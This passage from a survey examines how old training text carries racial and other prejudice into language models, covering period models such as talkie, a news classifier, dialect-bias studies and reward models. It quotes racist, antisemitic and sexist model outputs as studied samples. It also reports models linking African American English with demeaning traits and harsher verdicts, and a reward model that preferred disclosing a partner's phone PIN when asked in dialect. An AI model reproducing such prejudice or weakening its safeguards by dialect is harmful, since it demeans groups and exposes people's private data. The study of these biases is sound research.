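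*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, found a similar split. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period text cut its average error in matching a requested date from about 27 years to 3. Its score for writing passages that suited a given historical setting rose from 44 to 54, but its score for filling gaps in period texts fell from 66 to 39. A fine-tuned model can therefore match the style of a period more closely than it matches the period's reasoning. Developers can avoid this mismatch by pretraining only on old text, as they did for Talkie and other period models.

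### A newspaper's label for Black people

In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) noticed that a tool researchers were already using to sort news by topic had a label called "blacks". The tool is a classifier, a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot. It converts an article's words into word embeddings learned from Google News, then gives each of 600 labels a probability. It had learned the labels from the *New York Times* archive for 1987 to 2007, in which staff had marked 22,332 articles, or 1.2%, with "blacks".

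In this case the dated framing is partly in the labels. Someone at the newspaper labeled certain stories "blacks", and the classifier learned to imitate those decisions. In the archive, 17% of the articles with that label were also labeled "discrimination".

To find out which words triggered the label, the researchers used LIME, a method that makes many copies of an article with small changes, such as missing words, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the words that remain, so a word gets a large weight if the score drops when it is absent. They ran it on 20 articles from each of four collections, with 1,000 altered copies per article. Two collections came from the archive, one of articles with the label and one of articles without it. The other two were from April 2023, one from national news outlets and one from outlets serving Black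 communities.

Words such as "racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" pushed the score up. Terms for Asian Americans, Jewish people and LGBTQ people were not among the most influential words. The list is only a rough guide to what the classifier responds to, because the method treats words as if each acted separately and 80 articles is a small sample.

The researchers also read the 25 highest-scoring articles in each collection. Many of those from the labelled archive and the 2023 national news were about police, juries and lawsuits, while those from Black outlets covered a wider range of subjects. Among articles that passed the classifier's cut-off of 0.2, those from Black outlets also scored lower than those from the other collections, even though one would most expect the label to apply to them. The classifier had learned how one large newspaper wrote about Black people,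 and the editors of the Black outlets made different choices.

Tests on individual recent stories gave uneven results. A Fox News article about anti-Asian hate during the COVID-19 pandemic scored 0.35, mainly because it contained the word "racism", while a CNN article on the same subject scored 0.04. Labels for Asian people were too rare in the archive to be among the 600, so neither story could receive one. Three of four articles about Black Lives Matter scored between 0.65 and 0.77, with "Black" as the strongest cue. The fourth, about the movement's fundraising, scored 0.02. It mostly used the abbreviation "BLM", which in American newspapers of the 1990s would usually have meant the Bureau of Land Management.

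These examples are striking, but there are very few of them. In *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, a summary for the news-research project Media Cloud, Savage (2025) writes that the label often worked as a general "racism detector". The paper more cautiously reports that the label responds to the word "racism" but often misses stories that discuss racism in other terms.

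The age of the training text clearly explains the failure on "BLM", since the movement did not exist in 2007. It is less certain that age explains the link between "racism" and the label. That link might come from the way the newspaper indexed stories, the Google News embeddings, or the simplicity of the classifier. Training the same classifier on recent articles would help separate these explanations, but the study has no such comparison.

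Whatever the source of the errors, an editor who used this label to recommend stories or search an archive would miss some coverage of Black Americans, particularly from Black outlets, and the stories it did find would too often be about crime and discrimination. Bhargava and colleagues recommend that newsrooms test such tools on current stories before adopting them, especially on subjects that are sensitive for their own readers, and find out what text the tools learned from. They doubt that commercial vendors will disclose that text unless many customers demand it together. A newsroom can test on current stories alone, without other customers' help, and a few articles containing "BLM" would have been enough to expose the problem.

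## Talkie and other models trained only on old text

A modern model fine-tuned on old novels keeps its knowledge of later events. Period models avoid this because developers pretrain them on old text alone. Developers mostly build them to study the past or to test whether a model can predict events that aren't in its training data. The models also help show where racist framings come from, since nearly everything they learn comes from old text.

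The main example is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They released it in April 2026 as a download and as a web chatbot, and planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, that summer. In September, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues were still using the 13-billion-parameter version, which they called one of the largest of its kind (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

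### Talkie and its modern twin

The training text consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because later American publications were still in copyright. They used mainly English text because checking old documents requires close familiarity with them, and all three are native English speakers.

To find out what the old text changes, they also trained a "modern twin" on the web dataset FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. The twin did better on general knowledge, although leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

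Scanning errors probably account for some of the rest. In controlled tests, a model trained on ordinary OCR text reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same text with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer OCR systems make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old pages, which would defeat the purpose of training only on old text.

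Researchers could also use the twin to help determine the cause, by asking both base models the same questions about race. Levine and colleagues report only standard test scores for the pair.

### Training it to hold a conversation

Talkie's makers took questions and answers from old books with a regular structure, because ordinary chat transcripts would have taught the model modern facts and manners. The books included etiquette manuals (such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859), letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias.

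This was not enough to make talkie follow instructions well, and its makers next used a modern model, Anthropic's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.6. Talkie answered a range of invented prompts, Claude judged the answers, and further training made the preferred ones more likely. The average score Claude gave talkie for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In a final round, the makers trained talkie on selected conversations between it and another Claude model.

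Levine and colleagues acknowledge that a modern judge inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period. After this kind of training, an earlier version of talkie answered in numbered lists, like a web article. The researchers hope to use period models as judges in future.

Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM, their model with a 1913 cut-off. They accepted an example answer only if its words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". This keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, though Claude wrote the questions for the smaller of their two training sets. Luo and colleagues also tested talkie and TypewriterLM on events from before each model's cut-off date. Under strict marking, which required the right year, talkie recalled 34.5% of the events and the better version of TypewriterLM recalled 6.2%.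 Talkie is nearly twice the size and was trained on far more text, so the gap does not show how much the stricter method reduced recall.

Claude, as a judge from 2026, is unlikely to have favoured racist answers from talkie and may well have marked them down, so any racism left in the chatbot is probably there despite some pressure against it.

### Facts from after 1930

Later text can enter the corpus if a library records the wrong date for a book, or if an old book has a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues removed suspect documents using a classifier based on telltale sequences of words, but it missed some. The output of an earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws. The released model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

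Little text from after the cut-off seems to have leaked into these models' training data. Luo and colleagues asked talkie about 1,025 events from after its cut-off. It showed knowledge of about nine (0.9%) under lenient marking and none under strict marking. TypewriterLM had a similar rate of leaks. Its makers traced two of them, including one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that the library had dated by their first volume, so issues from decades later passed the filter.

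Leaked facts are easy to recognise, but Luo and colleagues point out that leaked social values are much harder to detect. If a few modern histories of segregation got into talkie's training text, they would probably make its answers about race more modern. Leakage is therefore a poor explanation for a racist answer, though it might explain an unexpectedly tolerant one.

### A model with no single date

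Talkie's makers advertise it as a language model "from 1930". The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that he asked 100 separate copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. Asked for the current American president, one copy might name Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930, while another named James Buchanan and predicted that Abraham Lincoln would succeed him.

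Breen also asked 70 copies of the model about their profession, age and home. They overwhelmingly described themselves as men, and surprisingly often said they lived in London. They gave occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman, the sort of people who wrote for print in the nineteenth century.

Breen attributes the chatbot's manner to its post-training. On this account, the base model contains information about the 1920s, but the etiquette manuals made the chatbot talk like someone in a late Victorian parlour. This is plausible, and repeating the question about the year with differently tuned versions would test it. By contrast, when Underwood and colleagues asked talkie to write as if in particular years between 1831 and 1930, its style was on average about 13 years too late. They think this is because the training text contains more books from later decades.

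Talkie's racism may not be an accurate record of 1930, because a chatbot that responds as if the year were anywhere between 1860 and 1930 can mix the arguments of slaveholders with those of later segregationists. In 1860 slavery was still legal in much of the United States. By 1930 it had been gone for two generations, and defenders of racial hierarchy argued mainly for segregation.

### The answer about a Black professor

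The best-known example of talkie's racism comes from *The Archive is Not a Toy*, in which Polay, Farr and Jack asked the model whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Its answer was no, on the grounds that "the association would be injurious" to the child. The answer also included the claims that Black and white people should stay separate and that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. The critics also quote output that describes women as intellectually inferior to men.

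The answer about the professor is a racist rationalisation, even without a slur, because it presents an argument for segregation as concern for a child. It also closely resembles what defenders of segregated schools wrote at the time.

Talkie's defence of segregation almost certainly comes from old text. Its pretraining data contained very little else, its first round of tuning also used old books, and neither leakage nor a modern judge is likely to have added such a defence. A similar answer from a commercial assistant would be much weaker evidence that old text was the cause. Still, this single answer does not show which documents were responsible, how often talkie responds this way, or whether a slightly different question would change its reply.

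After the release, the makers added a filter to the website. A model from the Qwen3Guard family checks users' messages and talkie's replies. When it flags a reply, the website hides the text behind a notice that it may be inappropriate, with a button to show it anyway. The downloadable version doesn't have this filter.

### Whose past the model describes

Polay and colleagues, who are doctoral students in history and computer science, think such a filter misses the main problem. They argue that talkie's training text represents a narrow group of mostly white, male and elite writers, and that the makers chose it because it was easy to obtain. The makers have not released a list of their sources, but the critics infer from the makers' public statements that the corpus leaves out handwritten documents, which would include most letters and diaries.

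Farr met two of the makers five months before the release and asked what the corpus would include and how they would acknowledge its gaps. According to the critics, the makers showed only vague interest. In their announcement, they thank Farr for helpful discussions.

The critics describe talkie's claim about women as a view held largely by the white elite, but such views were probably more widespread. In 1930, many American states required Black and white children to attend separate schools. When Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people, in 1958, only 4% approved. Talkie's answer about the professor may be fairly close to what many white Americans would have said.

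Their argument about who is missing is stronger. A Black parent in 1930 would have answered the question differently, and so would a Black professor. Historians recover such perspectives from oral traditions or by reading colonial ledgers against the grain, but a model trained to predict printed text has no equivalent method. Polay and colleagues concede that the handwritten, ephemeral and multilingual sources needed for anything like a full archive do not yet exist in machine-readable form. The makers therefore could not have downloaded a representative corpus, but they could have published what they used and perhaps given more weight to Black newspapers and other printed replies.

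The format makes the gap harder to notice. A reader who finds a segregationist argument in a book can see who wrote it, when and for whom, but Talkie gives the same argument in the first person, with no author, under a label suggesting that it represents 1930. Polay and colleagues say that a casual user has no reason to doubt that the answer was broadly accepted. They would replace the notice about inappropriate content with a warning that the answer is probably incomplete and at best reflects a narrow perspective.

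### The case for leaving the prejudice in

According to Polay and colleagues, the makers of talkie said that adding guardrails in post-training would mean putting "their thumb on the scale". The critics reply that the makers had already done so when they chose the training documents.

Other developers have defended unfiltered period models at greater length, though their models are smaller and none attracted as much public attention as talkie:

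| Model | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | English, 1800–1875, 16 billion words | 1.2 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918, 3.1 billion words | up to 349 million |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913, 54 billion tokens | 7.2 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Text up to cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, 80 billion tokens | 4 billion |
| talkie | English, before 1931, 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |

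Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, argue for what they call archival honesty. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of their corpus, male pronouns outnumber female ones five to one, and India is mentioned more often than any country except England and France. They left these imbalances in place. In their view, a Victorian model trained to refuse to make racist or imperialist statements is useless for studying the history of racism and empire, and correcting the model would falsify the record.

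They illustrate this with a map of 50 words connected with civilisation and empire, placed according to how TimeCapsule represents them. "Progress" appears near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". On a map from BERT, a language model trained on modern text, it appears near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". TimeCapsule's grouping seems to reflect the idea of a civilising mission, as one would expect from its corpus. The evidence is only suggestive, because the mapping method, t-SNE, reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort distances, and because the two models differ in design as well as in training text. Counting how often the words occur together in the original documents would be a more direct test and would not need a language model.

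It is also unclear how much history TimeCapsule has learned. In the test by Luo and colleagues, an earlier release from the same project answered no questions about events before 1875 correctly under strict marking. Its makers read some of its mistakes as clues to Victorian thinking. When given the word "computer", for example, it wrote about a diseased lung, a connection they trace through calculation and mortality statistics. But a small model could also produce that sentence simply because its output is incoherent.

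Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, makes a similar case for a set of Polish models. Polish print of the period contains a lot of antisemitic, nationalist, colonial and misogynist writing, and Kocur says that suppressing it in the output would make the models less useful for historical research.

### An antisemitic sample and a neutral one

Kocur gave two of the models the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia". Galicia was a province of Austria-Hungary with a large Jewish population. The model with 107 million parameters continued with a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The model with 349 million parameters produced text resembling a population report. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000 and, three lines later, the number of all Jews there at 82,000.

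Neither model's output mentioned Jews when the prompt was the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that". The larger model generated an announcement that a lieutenant-colonel's widow had given birth to a son in London, followed by text about an art exhibition and a meeting of millers. The smaller model generated a report of an arrest, then a joke that made no sense.

The contrast shows that the prompt matters a great deal. "The Jewish question" was a phrase that antisemites used, so it makes antisemitic continuations more likely. To test the larger model without such a cue, Kocur ran it on 2,577 openings taken from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12% of the continuations, 320 in all, mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged three to be prejudiced.

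Three out of 32 is 9%, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from about 3% to 24%. If the word list that found the 320 continuations missed few prejudiced ones, roughly 1% of all the continuations were prejudiced (range about 0.4% to 3%). Any one continuation of a newspaper paragraph is therefore unlikely to be prejudiced, but at that rate a chatbot with thousands of users would produce prejudiced text many times a day.

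The rate also depends on the judge. Kocur had five modern language models apply the same written criterion to 301 continuations that an earlier word list had flagged. One model classified 6% as prejudiced and another 40%. Kocur sensibly relied on the human reading, but this means the main evidence is one person's judgement of 32 passages.

### What the two sides disagree about

Kocur and the makers of TimeCapsule accept more of the critics' case than their defence of unfiltered models suggests. Kocur advises against releasing a public chat version without both a filter and a visible explanation of what the model is. Grigorian and Yaghoobian say period models should be specialised tools for scholars and artists, and that their argument does not imply that the models should be widely used as chatbots. They also admit that their corpus comes mostly from elite authors at the centre of the British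 Empire and includes little by working-class or colonised people. By these standards, talkie's public website needed a filter and an explanation from the start.

How much an intervention limits research depends on where developers make it. Removing text before training changes everything the model learns, and historians can't recover the missing material from the model. Training the chatbot to refuse affects only the tuned version, so researchers can still use the base model if the developers release it. A filter on a website changes neither version, so it doesn't affect researchers who can download the model. Research value is therefore a strong argument against removing text, a weaker one against chatbot refusals, and hardly an argument against a notice with a button.

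A filter is most likely to catch the tavern-keeper passage, because its hostility is obvious. The passage with impossible population figures might well get through, since it reads like a government report, and a reader could take the figures for facts. Explaining where the text comes from would help with both passages, which is a reason to prefer the kind of notice that Polay and colleagues propose.

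Luo and colleagues say that TypewriterLM reflects only one possible view of the world from 1913 and may produce offensive text. They say the risks may grow as period models become more capable, so they promise safety warnings and guardrails in future public releases. They do not say whether the guardrails would be refusals, filters or something else.

The makers of Ranke-4B focus on a different problem, hindsight. A historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and a model trained on modern text has the same limitation. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say that their models reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgements more reliably because the training text stops at a fixed date. They also report a warning that a researcher named Ahmad gave at their workshop in Zurich. Archives survive unevenly and libraries digitise them unevenly, so models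 trained on them may reproduce colonial hierarchies, which a strict cut-off date does not prevent.

### Answering from a stated social position

If talkie usually sounds like a London gentleman, a user might ask it to write in someone else's voice. Chronologic, a benchmark by Underwood and colleagues, tests whether models can do this. It has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. The researchers added less common perspectives, including books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo.

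Each question comes with a description of who is answering. For questions of fact, this may be only a nationality and a date, but for matters of opinion it describes the author and the kind of book. One question asks how central Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. The model must answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, nationalist and historian, might have in 1922. In his book, Basu credits Indians, who founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his memorandum.

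The model also has to avoid answers that would suit someone else. One wrong option comes from the Hunter Commission, which reported on Indian education for the colonial government in 1882, and describes Macaulay's advocacy as decisive. The passage is authentic, fits the general period and answers the question, but it takes the colonial government's position. A model that has learned a single "Victorian" voice might well choose it.

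Underwood and colleagues score models in two ways. With downloadable models, they measure which of the possible answers the model finds most probable. With any model, they can also let it write freely and then compare its answer with the genuine one and with several wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5 judges each pair, using a list of reasons for rejecting an answer to that question. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the wins and losses into a strength θ for each answer:

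probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*i* − θ*j*))

Two equally strong answers each win half the time, and an answer that is stronger by 1 wins about 73% of the time. The researchers then convert the gap between the model's answer and the genuine ones into a score out of 100, where an answer as strong as the average genuine one gets 90.

Six people also compared 90 pairs of answers. They agreed with the automatic ranking 69% of the time and with one another 67% of the time, so the automatic judge is about as good as a second human reader on a task that people find hard.

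To check that the descriptions make a difference, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions. Its score fell from 68 to 54 on tasks that required writing a suitable passage or line of dialogue, but by only 6 or 7 points on the other tasks. The model was evidently using the descriptions, especially on the writing tasks, where social position mattered most.

Talkie's results depend on how it is tested. When the researchers compared probabilities, its base model chose the genuine passage in 25% of the questions that called for one, compared with 14% for its modern twin. Since the twins share a design, this is good evidence that old text helps a model recognise old perspectives. But most of these questions have four to eight options, so 25% is not far above guessing. In free writing, the chat version scored 33 on the tasks that required a passage or dialogue,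 while GPT-5.6 scored 72. The researchers did not repeat the wrong-description test on talkie, so it is unclear how far, if at all, it can change its position.

Underwood and colleagues found a different weakness in the leading modern models, which exaggerate whatever in old writing departs most from today's norms. For example, they make female characters too pious. If the same is true of race, a modern assistant playing a Victorian may be more crudely racist than most Victorian authors. That would make it a poor substitute for a period model when studying how ordinary prose justified racial hierarchy.

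### An experiment on readers

Polay and colleagues worry about what talkie's users will conclude about the past. Yakura and colleagues studied a related belief, the "illusion of moral decline", in an experiment with 240 adults in the United States and Britain. This is the common belief that people used to be kinder and more honest, which surveys repeated over several decades suggest is false.

Participants first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The researchers then randomly assigned 121 participants to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, told them about the assigned model and checked that they understood what it was trained on.

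After a short conversation with the model and a practice round, each participant tried to predict how it would complete four sentences. These came from a set of 12 on contested subjects, including abortion, the death penalty, married women's paid work, interracial marriage, same-sex relations and employing an openly homosexual teacher. Participants had to guess both the model's verdict and its reason, and had up to three attempts, with a score after each. Talkie's answer on interracial marriage was that such marriages are "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

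Participants then had another free conversation with the model and repeated the ratings. The typical session took 22 minutes.

For each participant, the researchers subtracted the rating of people 100 years ago from the rating of people today. A negative score means the participant believes in moral decline. They then subtracted the score before the conversation from the score afterwards, so a positive change means the belief in decline has weakened. For example, a participant who first gives people today a 4 and people 100 years ago a 6 has a score of −2. If the ratings afterwards are 4 and 5, the score is −1, and the change is −1 − (−2) = +1.

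The average change was 0.87 points in the talkie group and 0.08 in the GPT-5.5 group. The difference between the groups was 0.79 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.15. Almost all of the change came from lower ratings of the past:

| Average rating | Talkie, before | Talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
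| People 20 years ago | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.45 |

Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group. The talkie group also became more critical of how well people 100 years ago had lived up to their own values, by 0.61 points more than the other group. The share of the talkie group who said directly that people value morality less today than a century ago fell from 61% to 41%, while in the other group it fell from 54% to 50%.

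### What the change in ratings means

Because the researchers assigned the models at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the sessions with talkie lowered people's opinion of the past. The reason for this effect is less clear. Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size, style and ability, and the talkie group knew that their model represented an earlier time, which may have encouraged them to revise their views of that time. Yakura and colleagues suggest using talkie's modern twin in a future comparison, which would remove some of these differences.

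The choice of sentences probably increased the effect. The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12, and several were about subjects on which attitudes have changed most. Participants also steered their free conversations towards women's rights, racial equality and homosexuality. Some noticed that talkie endorsed equality in general but not when they asked about particular groups. The ratings were about whether people in the 1920s valued kindness or honesty, and none of this is direct evidence about that.

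The lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate either. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's answers on eight of the subjects with the oldest available polls and found agreement on five. Those polls date from after 1930, so the comparison is rough. The researchers say that the model does not show what people in 1930 believed, yet participants lowered their ratings of the people of that time after talking to it. This supports the critics' concern that users will treat talkie's answers as evidence of what a whole society believed, even when they have been told what it is.

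The experiment also had better conditions than most conversations with talkie. Participants had to pass a test on how the model was trained, they used a moderated website, and the researchers told them at the end that the model's answers were not an endorsement of historical views. A casual visitor might react differently to the same answer about a Black professor. Participants gave their second ratings only minutes after the conversation, so the study does not show whether the change lasted.

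The researchers also did not measure prejudice. Participants in the talkie group were more likely to say that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but not significantly more likely to say that it had made them reconsider their own values. Some wrote that the world had improved greatly, or that talkie had made them think about how little freedom women once had. These comments suggest that many readers were repelled by what they read, but a few could still have found the arguments persuasive without the average rating of the past revealing it. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants about their attitudes to the groups that talkie demeans, before the conversation and again some weeks later.

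## Dialect and the racial stereotypes of 1933

Talkie defends segregation when a user asks about it. Modern assistants seldom do, so researchers need a test for racial prejudice that doesn't mention race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used dialect in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature*. They gave language models short texts in African American English and in Standardized American English, and recorded which adjectives, jobs and court verdicts the models linked with the speaker. The adjectives linked with African American English most closely resembled those that American college students chose for Black people in 1933. The evidence that the models learned these associations from text of that period is much weaker than the evidence that they are prejudiced.

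African American English has its own consistent grammar. "He be working", for example, means that he usually works, not that he is working now. Many listeners still hear the dialect as bad English. In earlier experiments, people rated a Black speaker as less educated and less trustworthy when he used it.

### The same message in two dialects

In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues played recordings of bilingual people speaking both their languages and asked listeners to judge the character of the speaker in each recording. Because the speakers were the same, a difference in the ratings had to come from the language. Linguists call this the matched-guise method.

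Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to text. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They placed each text in a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives coming next. For an adjective *x* and *n* pairs of texts, the association score is:

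q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(x | dialect text) / P(x | standard text) ]

A positive score means that the dialect makes the adjective more likely. In this example, the probabilities for "lazy" are invented:

| Pair | After the dialect text | After the standard text | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.69 |

The average is about 0.14, so the dialect typically makes "lazy" about 15% more likely. The word is unlikely after either text, and the score measures only how much the dialect changes its likelihood.

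Matching the meaning isolates the effect of dialect, but people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety. The results were similar, and the study mostly reports the two experiments together. It covers 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Every grammatical feature that the researchers tested separately strengthened the stereotypes, including "ain't", "finna" (about to) and leaving out "is". Texts with more of these features had a larger effect. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain the results.

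### The Princeton lists

In 1933 Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly asked a hundred Princeton students to choose from a list the five adjectives that best described each of ten ethnic groups. Other psychologists repeated the exercise in 1951 and 1969, and the three studies became known as the Princeton Trilogy. Another version followed in 2012. The adjectives for Black Americans became more favourable over time, though psychologists dispute whether the students' beliefs had changed or only what they were willing to say.

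Hofmann and colleagues ranked the same adjectives by their association with the dialect. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the top five included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The researchers also list these words among the top five for Black people in 1933 and 1951. The students had also chosen some positive words, such as "musical" and "religious". The models had more negative words in their place, such as "dirty" and "rude".

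To compare the full rankings, the researchers used average precision, a measure used to evaluate search engines. Suppose the students' top two adjectives are "lazy" and "ignorant", and a model ranks them first and fourth. The model's first adjective is a match, which gives a precision of 1, and two of its first four are matches, which gives 0.5. The average precision is therefore (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The researchers calculated this for the students' top one, top two and so on up to five, then averaged the results, which gives the students' first choices the most weight.

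The models agreed most with the 1933 students and less with each later group. Their agreement with the 2012 group was close to 0.162, the average score for random rankings. The comparison excludes GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide all the necessary probabilities.

The researchers then used ratings of how favourable each adjective sounds, on a scale from −2 to 2, where "cruel" scores −1.81 and "brilliant" 1.86. By this measure, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that experiments had recorded in people.

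That comparison is indirect, because the students described a group, whereas the models' scores measure how an adjective's probability changes between two versions of a tweet. A tweet about a bad dream doesn't suggest that the speaker is musical in either dialect, so the method may miss positive stereotypes that the students listed. The results are good evidence that the models associate the dialect with demeaning adjectives, but weaker evidence that they are more prejudiced than Princeton students were in 1933.

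### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

Hofmann and colleagues next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association score was −0.046, so the dialect made a typical occupation about 4.5% less likely. Jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist had the weakest links with the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. Singer, musician and comedian also ranked high, so a stereotype about Black entertainers did appear in this test.

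Across the 65 occupations with a prestige rating, a job's association with the dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. An increase of 0.1 in the association score went with a fall of about 0.8 points on the 1-to-9 prestige scale.

In the court experiments, the defendant's only statement was a tweet. The models chose conviction for 68.7% of the dialect texts and 62.1% of the standard ones. When the prompt said that the person had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the dialect texts and 22.8% of the standard ones. The conviction test excluded T5 because its vocabulary lacked the necessary words, and the "base" version of T5 did not follow the general pattern in the sentencing test.

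These percentages do not estimate how often a model would sentence someone to death, because the researchers adjusted each outcome's probability for its probability without any statement, then counted the outcome with the higher result. A court would also have other evidence, which might outweigh dialect or give the model more opportunities to be biased. But the statements had nothing to do with any crime, so there was no good reason for the dialect to make a difference.

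A smaller study produced mixed results with newer models. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku had to choose between janitor and software engineer as each speaker's job. It chose janitor for 14 of 15 dialect speakers and 8 of 15 standard speakers. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, and the study included several models and questions, so one such result is not very surprising. When asked whether the speaker was likely to get into trouble, the models nearly always answered "unlikely" for both dialects.

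### Open and hidden stereotypes after post-training

Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models about race openly, using the words "Black" and "White" instead of the tweets. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in the study that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, gave entirely positive top adjectives for Black people but entirely negative ones for speakers of the dialect.

To see what human feedback had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with the earlier GPT-3, which had no such training. They measured the strength of the 1933 stereotypes by subtracting the average association score of all other adjectives from that of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype:

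| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the 1933 stereotypes, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Strength of the 1933 stereotypes, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability of top adjectives, race named | 0.221 | 1.047 |
| Favourability of top adjectives, dialect only | −1.146 | −1.029 |

The answers about race improved considerably, but neither change in the dialect results was statistically significant, so the comparison does not show that human feedback made the hidden stereotypes worse. The gap between the answers about race and the dialect results did widen, which could mislead a developer who tests only for open stereotypes. Larger models had a similar gap. They predicted dialect text better and had weaker open stereotypes but stronger hidden ones.

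GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are not an ideal pair to compare, because OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on a newer base model. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining. They tested word associations instead of dialect. They asked the model openly how far it agreed that "black" was related to, say, a revolver, and tested it indirectly by asking it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

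Post-training reduced biased answers to the open questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised them from 64.1% to 91.4% on the indirect questions, where an unbiased model would score about 50%. When the researchers replaced the two colours with names such as DeShawn and Jake, however, the post-trained model scored only 38.5%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the post-trained model read "black" as a colour, so its training against racism had no effect. Part of the 91.4% may also have little to do with race, since English often uses "black" for bad things, as in "black mark". In a smaller Llama model, replacing the internal representation of the two words with one from a prompt about race reduced the biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. This result supports their explanation and suggests why the same training might not work on dialect, though they did not test that.

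### Dialect in the models that score answers

Developers often use a reward model in post-training, a separate model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The assistant learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model handles dialect badly, the assistant may learn to do the same.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They used grammar and spelling rules to convert the whole set into African American English. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the dialect version, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One model preferred a refusal when the user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the answer that gave the number when the question was "What my partner iPhone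 PIN?"

All 17 also scored standard English answers higher than the same answers in dialect, even when the question was in dialect. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to reply in standard English. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect preferred a chatbot that used standard English.

The results changed on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Six reward models scored standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no significant difference. Rule-based conversion can produce sentences that nobody would say, so the first result may partly reflect lower scores for odd text. However, the human-written texts were mostly tweets without a question, which reward models do not normally score. Neither test measured stereotypes about the speakers.

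### Two speakers side by side

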